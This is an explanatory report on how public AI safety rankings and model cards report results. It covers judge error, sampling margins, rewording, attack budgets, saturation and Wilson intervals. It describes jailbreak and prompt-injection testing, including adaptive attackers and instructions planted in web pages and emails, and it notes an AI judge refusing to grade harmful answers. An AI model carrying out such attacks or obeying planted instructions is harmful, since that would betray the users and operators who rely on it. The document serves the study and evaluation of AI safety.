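# How public safety rankings of frontier AI models should report their fragility

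## What safety rankings measure and how their results can change

A safety ranking is a public ordering or grading of AI models by how safely they behave. Universities, companies and non-profits publish rankings as leaderboards (web tables they update as new models arrive) or as indices that combine several tests into one grade. Developers also publish them as comparison tables in a model card (or system card), the document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. For most rankings, testers measure safety narrowly, by sending the model requests it should refuse and counting how often it helps anyway.

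### From a prompt to a place in the table

Suppose a tester wants to know how readily three chatbots, A, B and C, help with petty theft. The tester writes 200 requests on that theme, sends them all to each chatbot and stores the answers. One request is "How do I get into my neighbour's locked shed without the key?" A and B decline and suggest talking to the neighbour. C explains how to get in.

Next, a judge marks every answer safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, but with thousands of answers it is usually another AI model following written instructions about what counts as unsafe. The judge marks C's answer about the shed unsafe. Out of 200 answers from each model, it marks 14 of A's, 18 of B's and 40 of C's unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is the share of a model's answers that the judge marks as violating the test's safety rules, so the rates are 7% for A, 9% for B and 20% for C.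 The shed answer accounts for half a percentage point of C's rate. Sorting the three rates gives the ranking.

Real rankings are more complicated at each step. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule) for Stanford's leaderboard. It averages two AI judges' marks on four of the benchmarks, then takes the mean over all five. One of the five, Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without such requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

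*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry non-profit. MLCommons says its official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. A panel of judge models assesses the responses, and MLCommons keeps the models' identity secret because a developer who had the panel could use it as a filter and score perfectly. MLCommons then divides each tested model's unsafe-response rate by that of a reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", from 0.5 to below 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". ("Excellent" requires an unsafe-response rate of about 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference system's rate.) If the reference system had a rate of 6% on the petty-theft test, A would have a ratio of 1.17 and earn "Good", while B would have a ratio of exactly 1.5 and earn "Fair". With one fewer unsafe answer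 out of 200, B would also have earned "Good".

Even the averaging requires deciding how to count partly safe answers, in which the model declines but then gives some useful information. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, compared several defensible ways of counting them. The order of the models changed substantially between methods on three benchmarks but hardly changed on a fourth, where few answers were ambiguous.

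### Plain requests and attacks

When a tester alters the prompts to get past a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), the unsafe-response rate is instead called the attack success rate. A static attack uses the same prompt, fixed in advance, on every model. In an adaptive attack, a person or program reads the model's reply, revises the prompt and tries again.

Static attacks alone can change a safety ranking. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, first as written and then with automated alterations. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

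An attack success rate also depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, amount of time or money that the test allows the attacker. Rates measured with very different budgets should not be listed in the same column. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one method got a single scored try per request and another got 392. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on any one try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

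Testers can run the same benchmark in different ways. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presents a Microsoft ranking for customers that orders models by attack success rate on HarmBench. The original HarmBench wraps its requests in 16 attack methods. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, version 1.17.0 of the HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests without these attacks and uses a different judge, so the two leaderboards' HarmBench scores measure different things.

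### The bare model and the deployed system

A bare model is the trained model alone, while a deployed system is what a customer uses and may include filters that screen requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the customer. MLCommons' benchmark can test either, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains, and it is easy to mix the two in one table by accident. Ghosh and colleagues note that they accessed some models through the developer's service, where the developer can add safeguards. A publicly downloadable model comes without those safeguards unless the tester installs them.

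A June 2026 release shows how much this matters. Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they do, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who sends Fable 5 a set of hacking requests is therefore largely scoring the classifiers and Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the switch to Opus 4.8 happens in under 5% of ordinary sessions, but a benchmark of hacking requests consists almost entirely of the kind of request that triggers it.

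A ranking can reasonably test either the bare model or the whole system. A company that will download a model and run it without filters needs the bare model's score, while one that will buy access through the developer needs the whole system's score. If the ranking lists only the model's name, readers can't tell which score they are seeing.

### Ordinary measurement error

Any score from a test like this has some measurement error, which is the difference between that score and the one the same test would give with unlimited prompts, many repeated runs and a faultless judge. Ghosh and colleagues list three sources. The prompts are a sample, and another 200 requests about petty theft might well put B ahead of A. Models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request today and help with the same request tomorrow. Judges also make mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues say are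 the largest source of error in their experience.

Judge mistakes are especially damaging to rankings because they can affect systems' scores differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each give in to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate averages 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Suppose each system gives 100 answers, 50 of them unsafe, and the judge makes 20 mistakes on each set. If it catches 38 of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 8 safe ones, it counts 46 unsafe answers. If it catches 45 of the second system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 15 safe ones, it counts 60.

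A safety ranking can depend on the judge's instructions as well as on the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to HarmBench once and had the same AI judge mark them under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's unsafe-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions. Two models in the middle of the table, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed places depending on the version, but DeepSeek V3 came last under all twelve. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment cannot identify the best version, but it does show which differences between models hold across all the versions tested.

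### Three kinds of fragility

A tester could eliminate all of that error and still publish a ranking that a small change in the test would overturn. The three causes are sensitivity to rewording, failure against attackers who adapt, and saturation.

Rewording means changing how a request is phrased while keeping what it asks for. Someone might put the shed question as "My neighbour's shed is locked and I haven't got the key, what are my options?", or might ask it in Chinese. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models (all since superseded) in five forms each. These are the unsafe-response rates for three of the forms, with each model's place in brackets:

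| Model | Original wording | Chinese translation | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% (1) | 6.2% (1) | 6.2% (1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% (2) | 13.5% (3) | 8.4% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% (3) | 7.8% (2) | 7.3% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% (4) | 15.1% (4) | 10.8% (5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% (5) | 20.0% (5) | 6.8% (2) |

DeepSeek-V3's rise from last to second is somewhat suspect because the judge found that the indirect questions kept the original intent only 82% of the time, so some of them were simply milder requests. The Chinese translations kept it 94% of the time and still swapped second and third place. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these changes. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at the lowest randomness setting, and none of the 370 verdicts changed for either model. Rewording requests can change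 a ranking even when nobody is attacking the models and their scores are far apart.

Failure against attackers who adapt is a different weakness. A model may refuse every ordinary rewording of the shed question and still fail against a persistent attacker, because ordinary rewordings aren't chosen to find weak spots. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who tailored attacks to one model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses than their benchmark reports. They also describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, in which fewer than five rounds of revision raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78%. Techniques that worked on one system in that study often worked less well on another, so adaptive attacks can change the models' ranking as well as their failure rates. Conley and Chang (2026) report in *Proprietary Problems* that a test with several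 conversational turns ranked developers' closed models differently from a test with one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best-scoring models. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* covers 100 blunt requests about severe harms. If the top three models give 0, 0 and 1 unsafe answers on such a set, a single reply decides third place. Stanford AIMS marks SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, and these are three of the five benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues originally combined. Liu concedes, in the announcement of Microsoft's own ranking, that most safety benchmarks have this problem. Saturation can occur even when the models have no weaknesses. If ten models refused all 100 requests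 in any wording and under any attack, their scores would be perfectly stable, but the order among them would still be meaningless.

Using more prompts and a better judge reduces measurement error, but it doesn't fix a test that uses only one phrasing, only static attacks, or only easy prompts. Publishing a margin of error therefore addresses measurement error but not the other three problems.

### Who relies on the order

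Ghosh and colleagues designed their single overall grade for people without technical training who must decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Peter Mattson, one of the benchmark's chairs, likewise described grades that a non-expert can understand and reason with in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). This is a sensible aim, and it makes getting the ranking order right very important.

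A buyer might pay more for A than for B because of four answers out of 200, or choose the winner of a test of deployed systems and then run the model without the rest of the system. A journalist might name a "safest model" when the benchmark can't distinguish the top ten. The stakes are higher for a regulator, who might clear a model that does well on static attacks but fails against a persistent adversary, or hold one back because the judge misclassifies its style of refusal. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions between tests of two versions of a model may mistake a drop in unsafe answers for progress and release the new version because of it.

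Readers should be able to tell which differences in rank would hold after a reasonable change in the test. A change is reasonable if another competent tester could have made it and still measured what the ranking is meant to measure. New prompts on the same theme, different phrasing and another defensible judge all qualify. Whether a new attacker qualifies depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Replacing static attacks with adaptive ones is reasonable for a ranking of "resistance to misuse", because people who misuse models adapt, but not for a ranking of only "refusal of plain requests", because the new test would measure something else.

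By that standard, Zhang's readers can rely on DeepSeek V3's last place but not on the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A monthly index from the security company F5 is harder to interpret. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where a higher score means better resistance to common attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano scored 91.49 in May, 74.73 in June, 76.08 in July and 91.68 in August. The tables don't explain these changes. OpenAI may have altered the model or its filters, or F5 Labs may have altered the attacks, and a customer choosing a supplier in June had no way to know which.

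## What leaderboards, model cards and indices disclose now

A customer puzzled by F5 Labs' June score for GPT-5.4 Nano would want to know its margin of error and whether it holds when someone rewords the requests. They would also want to know how many attempts the attacker got, how often the judge marks answers wrongly, when the testers ran the test, and whether the result is still current. These questions apply to almost any safety ranking, and publishers differ a good deal in which ones they answer.

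Scale AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, has run two relevant leaderboards. *Adversarial Robustness* ranks eight models by how many of 1,000 hostile prompts draw a seriously harmful answer, and *Fortress* ranks several dozen models on hostile prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Stanford's HELM Safety, which Kaiyom and colleagues launched in 2024, averages five benchmarks. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Giskard, 2025), from a testing company, covers jailbreaks, harmful advice, bias and invented facts in English, French and Spanish. Developers also publish their own documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a long section on attacks.

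The entries for HELM Safety and Phare describe the posts that announced them.

| Source | Margin of error | Rewording of plain requests | Attack budget | Judge error | Date and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Adversarial Robustness | Yes | No | One fixed prompt | No rate, but a full account of the human review | Deprecated as of January 2025 |
| Scale AI, Fortress | Yes | No | One fixed prompt | No | Neither |
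| Kaiyom and colleagues, HELM Safety | No | No | Not stated | How often judges fail to give a mark, but not how often they mark wrongly | Dated model versions, no expiry |
| Giskard, Phare V2 | No | Three languages only | Not stated | No | December 2025, no expiry |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | On the fixed jailbreak tests | No | Yes, by number of attempts | No | September 2026, with a log of changes |

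Dates are common, and three of the five publish a margin of error for at least some scores. Only OpenAI among the five reports success by number of attempts, though FAR.AI goes further on its own leaderboard by estimating what an attack costs. Notices that a result has lapsed are just as rare. Nobody in the table systematically rewords plain requests or publishes how often the judge marks answers wrongly.

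### Margins of error and tied places

On its older leaderboard, Scale AI prints a margin of error beside each score but ranks models by score alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro is first with 8 ± 8 violations per 1,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 405B is second with 10 ± 8, Claude 3 Opus is third with 13 ± 9, and so on down to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, sixth with 20 ± 11. The ranges of all six models include everything from 9 to 16 violations, so all six could have the same true rate. GPT-4o, last with 67 ± 17, clearly did worse than those six, and Mistral Large, seventh with 37 ± 14, clearly did worse than the top three. The ranking therefore shows eight levels of safety, although the data support only two or three.

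Scale AI handles this better on its Fortress leaderboard, where models with similar scores share a place. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives usable help to a wrongdoer. A model's average risk score is the percentage of these questions answered "yes". Two models share first place, with scores of 8.24 ± 1.93 and 9.63 ± 2.11.

Even with ties, models with similar scores can rank several places apart. A model at 13.72 ± 1.85 shares third place and a model at 14.79 ± 2.49 shares eighth, although their scores differ by only about one point, which is less than either margin. Scale AI gives no rule for where one tied group ends and the next begins. Any method that sorts models into groups will separate some with similar scores, so a publisher that groups models needs to state its rule.

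Fortress also reports how often a model refuses harmless prompts, which the five questions leave out. Scale AI pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. In one of its rankings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 share first place with risk scores of 12.96 and 16.01, but Claude refused 21% of the harmless prompts and o3 refused 7%. A buyer choosing between them would probably care more about the difference in refusals than about the three-point difference in risk.

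HELM Safety's launch post gives no margins of error. Kaiyom and colleagues report HarmBench scores to three decimal places from a set of 321 prompts. GPT-4o mini scores 0.849 and GPT-4o scores 0.829, a gap equivalent to six or seven prompts. The post does warn that the high scores at the top suggest saturation, and that the best models are still very likely to behave unsafely in some ways.

### What publishers reveal about their judges

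Publishers tend to describe their judges in detail but not report how often the judges are wrong. For *Adversarial Robustness*, Scale AI had one human annotator rate each answer and a second review the rating. Three safety specialists then had to agree independently before an answer counted as seriously harmful. The process is careful, but requiring all three to agree lowers the count. If each specialist recognised a seriously harmful answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would agree on only 73% of such answers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Scale AI doesn't report how often the specialists disagreed, so outsiders can't estimate the effect.

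For Fortress, three AI models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer the yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer counts. All three also appear in the ranking, and a model might be lenient towards answers written in its own style. The majority rule limits the effect of one lenient judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks poorly, so there is little sign that its own judging helped it much. Readers would need the judges' error rates on each model's answers to rule out a smaller bias.

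Kaiyom and colleagues come closest to reporting judge error, because they found that some judge models refused to grade answers. They gave four candidate judges the answers that had caused the most trouble, DBRX-Instruct's responses to HarmBench. GPT-4o returned a usable mark for every answer, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 99.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for only 72.8%, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text.

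When a judge refuses to mark unsafe answers, a model can look safer than it is, and the models with the worst answers benefit most. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them unsafe, and the judge declines to mark 27 of the unsafe ones. If the tester drops those 27, 23 of the remaining 73 answers are unsafe, and the unsafe-response rate falls from 50% to 32%. Kaiyom and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, but they don't report how often those judges mark answers incorrectly.

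Missing error rates also make it hard to compare models from the same company. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the model's "instant" version did worse on a jailbreak test than its predecessor. After investigating, OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, its word for the judge, and the rest to what looked like a real decline on some requests about illicit activity. It didn't report how many errors had each cause, so readers can't tell how much less safe the model had become.

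### Rewording and known attacks

Of these sources, Phare comes closest to testing rewording, because Giskard runs its tests in three languages. Models did worse in French and Spanish on invented facts and on some harmful advice, though these gaps were smaller in newer models. On most other tests, models did about equally well in all three languages. However, Giskard deliberately used different source material in each language for some tests, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate a weakness in the model from a difference in the questions. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, translated the same 370 requests and checked how many had kept their meaning.

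Giskard's jailbreak results are easier to interpret. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks, while every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and one resisted only 27%. Giskard gives no margins of error, but only a very large error could close a 25-point gap between these two groups of models. Giskard discloses that Google DeepMind is one of Phare's funders. The missing margins matter more for Giskard's other headline claim, that new flagship models are no better than those of 18 months earlier at avoiding invented facts. Finding no statistically significant improvement could mean that the models haven't improved or that the test was too small to detect an improvement, and a margin would help readers tell which.

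The attacks in Phare are all well documented in public, so a good score shows resistance to tricks that developers have had time to train against. A good score can also come from incompetence. Some attacks hide a request in a code or an elaborate role-play, and Giskard found that weaker models sometimes "resisted" because they couldn't work out the request. A later version of the same model that could read the code might score worse. A publisher could catch this by sending harmless requests in the same code and checking whether the model understands them.

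HELM Safety's launch post also shows that scores fell by about 26% on average across nine models when Kaiyom and colleagues attacked them with altered HarmBench prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 56% of its score, while GPT-4o mini lost 10%. Version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard leaves out these attacks, so its HarmBench column doesn't show how much each model's score falls under attack.

### Attacks in developers' own cards

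Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models were using only 12 as of March 2024. Developers mostly choose or build their own tests, and OpenAI's illustrate both the strengths and the problems of this approach.

OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra. One used a fixed set of attack prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI reported the share that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This was sensible because a model can learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's prompts without becoming more robust in general.

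Some of Astra's lead over older models could come from the choice of prompts, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for that. The attackers wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, as OpenAI points out when it explains the older models' low scores. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of 1,000 attacks, and their failures are independent. A tester who keeps only the 100 attacks that beat the old model will record a 100% failure rate for it and about 10% for the new one, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI's selection was presumably less extreme.

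In the other test, automated attackers read the model's replies and adjusted over several turns. OpenAI reports how the model's success varies with the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Few publishers are this strict. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training, and Astra did better against them than earlier models did. Both tests send prompts to the model without the classifiers that OpenAI runs in its products.

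Results tend to be reported less precisely outside the model card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, with no margin of error for either figure. A journalist is much more likely to quote those two numbers than a curve that plots results against attack budget.

OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra's per-query resistance rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran its own benchmark of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

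The same card contains failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% for the same kind of attack. The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest must come from other differences between the tests, such as harder attacks or different tasks. Gray Swan also tested a version with safeguards enabled, which should have lowered the failure rate it measured. Anyone ranking models by "prompt-injection resistance" could honestly list Astra as either 99.8% or 91.5% resistant.

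### Results that go out of date

A safety score can become obsolete in weeks. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most robust frontier model so far. It released the successor, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on that card, reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the new models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. A ranking that kept Astra's September score for its successor would not have shown the decline.

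Scores can change even before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model). According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them throughout testing. A table with a single row for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have reported almost no refusals or 100% refusals, depending on the week and the configuration.

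OpenAI warns in its model cards that its policies, graders and test sets change, so readers shouldn't compare scores from older cards with new ones. It also warns that an older model's score may come from a later version of that model than the one it launched. It keeps a dated log of corrections, which it used in September 2026 to replace Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had misconfigured the original run.

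Leaderboards do worse. Scale AI's Fortress page shows two undated rankings. o3 has the same risk score in both, 16.01, but it ties for first in one and for eighth in the other, which includes more models. The lower rank doesn't mean o3 has become less safe, but a salesperson could quote whichever rank suited the pitch. Scale AI did better on its older leaderboard. With almost no effort, it put the word "Deprecated" and a date directly under the title, so readers know not to treat the scores as current.

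### Comparing one company with another

Developers' model cards mostly compare a company's new model with its own older ones. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark is a partial exception, because both OpenAI and Anthropic report results after 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures: attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Astra's 8.5% is higher than all of these, but that may not justify ranking it last.

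The list might be right, since the gap between 2% and 8.5% is large. Before relying on it, a reader would need to confirm that Gray Swan used the same attacks for both companies. OpenAI specifies 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first and second quarters of 2026, and a benchmark that adds new attacks every quarter may well get harder. The reader would also need to know which safeguards were running. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so the 0.2-point gap between them could reflect the safeguards or noise.

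Anthropic also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, which operates a web browser for its user, failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but with only 129 scenarios, attacks with a true success rate of around 2% could still have failed every time.

Configuration also affects how models respond to ordinary harmful requests. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 also did better on claude.ai than through direct access without such instructions. A company that builds a product on direct access gets the less cautious behaviour unless it writes its own instructions.

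The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies rather than individual models. A panel of experts decides the grades, so the ranking depends on who sits on the panel and how the institute combines their opinions. Rewording prompts or changing the attack budget doesn't directly affect the ranking, because nobody prompts a model to produce the final grades.

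A single expert can determine which of two companies ranks higher. Suppose five experts grade two companies on a scale where A is worth 4 points and D is worth 1. The first company gets A, C, C, C and D, an average of 2.2. The second gets five Cs, an average of 2.0, and so ranks lower. Without the expert who gave the A, the first company's average would have been 1.75 and the order would have reversed. Such an index can report the equivalent of a margin of error by recalculating the ranking without each expert in turn and listing which places change. Experts can also grade only the evidence they have, so a company may rise by publishing a policy it has followed for years. Readers can infer little about a particular product from its company's grade. Anthropic, for example, released one model with two sets of safeguards.

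### How much of the public record is missing

Five sources are a small sample. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published test results, most of them about capability rather than safety, and shows what each publisher left out. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

An Evaluation Card combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. It labels every score at five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index that includes it, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. With these labels, readers could see that the HarmBench scores from Stanford and Microsoft are different measurements. The card also shows whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and whether results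 from different sources agree. Researchers see the missing technical details, and policymakers see a summary in plain language. Reuel and colleagues chose not to grade or rank the reporting.

They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that a second tester would need, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings on average and developers had reported none. Results for tests of AI agents never included the test plan or the limits on the test. Those limits are similar to the attack budget, since they can include how long an agent may keep trying.

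In addition, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had results from only one party. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues note that their 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, particularly on small benchmarks. Safety results are more independent than those in most fields. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results from tests of agents.

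The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. But their system had a detailed description on file for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark may have documentation that the system never collected. They also found that no benchmark had a recorded status of current, deprecated or superseded. The system relies on volunteers to enter that status and doesn't extract it from web pages, so it would miss a notice like the one on Scale AI's retired leaderboard unless somebody typed it in.

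## Calculating the error from sampling and from the judge

A publisher can calculate the margin of error on its scores from the test results. It can calculate its judge's error rates by having people mark some of the answers the judge marked.

### Variation between prompts and between runs

Chatbot A gave unsafe answers to 14 of 200 requests about petty theft, a rate of 7%. Two different kinds of model could produce that result. One always helps with the same 14 requests and never with the other 186. The other has a 7% chance of helping each time it receives any of the 200 requests.

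Suppose the tester now sends each request five times. For the first model, the repeats add no information, because the same 14 requests fail each time. The standard error (the typical gap between the measured failure rate and the rate over all requests of this kind) stays at 1.8 percentage points. For the second model, each repeat is as informative as a new request, so the tester effectively has 1,000 results and the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

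Real models lie somewhere in between. With n prompts and m runs of each, the standard error is

√((variance between prompts + variance between runs ÷ m) ÷ n)

Extra runs reduce only the error from variation between answers to the same prompt, while extra prompts also reduce the error from variation between prompts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) ran models five times on each of 30 competition maths problems. Their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide because 30 problems are a small sample of all possible problems. A tester who can collect 1,500 answers should therefore use 1,500 different prompts rather than 300 prompts sent five times each, if that many good prompts exist.

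Whether variation between prompts counts as error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026, NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included. The same distinction applies to unsafe answers. For the model that always fails on the same 14 requests, the rate on this benchmark is exactly 7%, with no error, but the generalized rate is 7% plus or minus 3.5 points.

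Readers of a safety ranking nearly always want generalized accuracy, because they don't care about those 200 requests in particular. NIST's summary, *New Report*, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also says that the usual textbook margin suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A publisher should therefore say which of the two its margin describes.

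Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It uses every model's answers to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model fails on a question, the other models' answers help show whether the question was hard or the model was weak. The researchers tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and the intervals were narrower. The method requires more assumptions about the data but offers ways to check some of them.

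It can also show whether a tester should add more prompts or more runs. According to NIST, the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the tables task, models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others, so adding questions would help most. On the fallacies task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated runs would help more than they would on the tables task. But none of the three benchmarks measures safety. When most models refuse nearly every request, there may be too few failures to estimate how difficult each request is.

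### How much safety results vary between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

Those figures overstate the problem for an ordinary benchmark, which uses one temperature and two labels. With the temperature fixed at zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, compared with 12% to 24% at the highest setting. Counting partial help as refusal lowered the average across all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%.

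For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The model's overall rate wasn't necessarily wrong by 7.5 points, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over hundreds of requests. The majority label is also a poor standard for safety. If a model gives unsafe help in 9 of 20 runs, the majority label for that request is "safe", while an average over the runs records it as 45% unsafe. Publishers who repeat their tests should report the average.

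In jailbreak tests, the rule for combining repeated runs can matter more than random variation. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried four attacks on five open models. They first counted an attack as successful if the judge marked it harmful once, and then only if the judge did so ten times out of ten. The stricter rule lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested, but the order of the attacks stayed the same.

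Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-attempt rates are inflated, but that depends on what the rate is meant to measure. If the judge marks an attack harmful nine times out of ten, the attack passes the ten-out-of-ten rule only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), yet a person who needs one usable answer will probably get it on the first try. The average over runs measures the risk per attempt, while the ten-out-of-ten rule measures how dependable an attack is. A table that mixes the two can rank models in the wrong order, so the publisher needs to state which rule it used and the number of runs.

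Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%. A publisher who runs each prompt once should repeat at least a sample of them to measure how much the verdicts change.

### A margin for one score

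Suppose a model gives 6 unsafe answers to 300 prompts, a rate of 2%. The textbook 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 300), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a range of 0.4% to 3.6%. This formula works badly near zero, which is where good models score. With 1 unsafe answer in 300, the range would start below zero. With none, the margin would be zero, which would wrongly imply that the model is certain never to give an unsafe answer.

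The Wilson interval fixes this. For an observed rate p from n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of 0.9% to 4.3% for 6 in 300, and 2.3% to 6.9% for 12 in 300. The first interval extends further above the observed 2% than below it, and an interval calculated this way can never go below zero.

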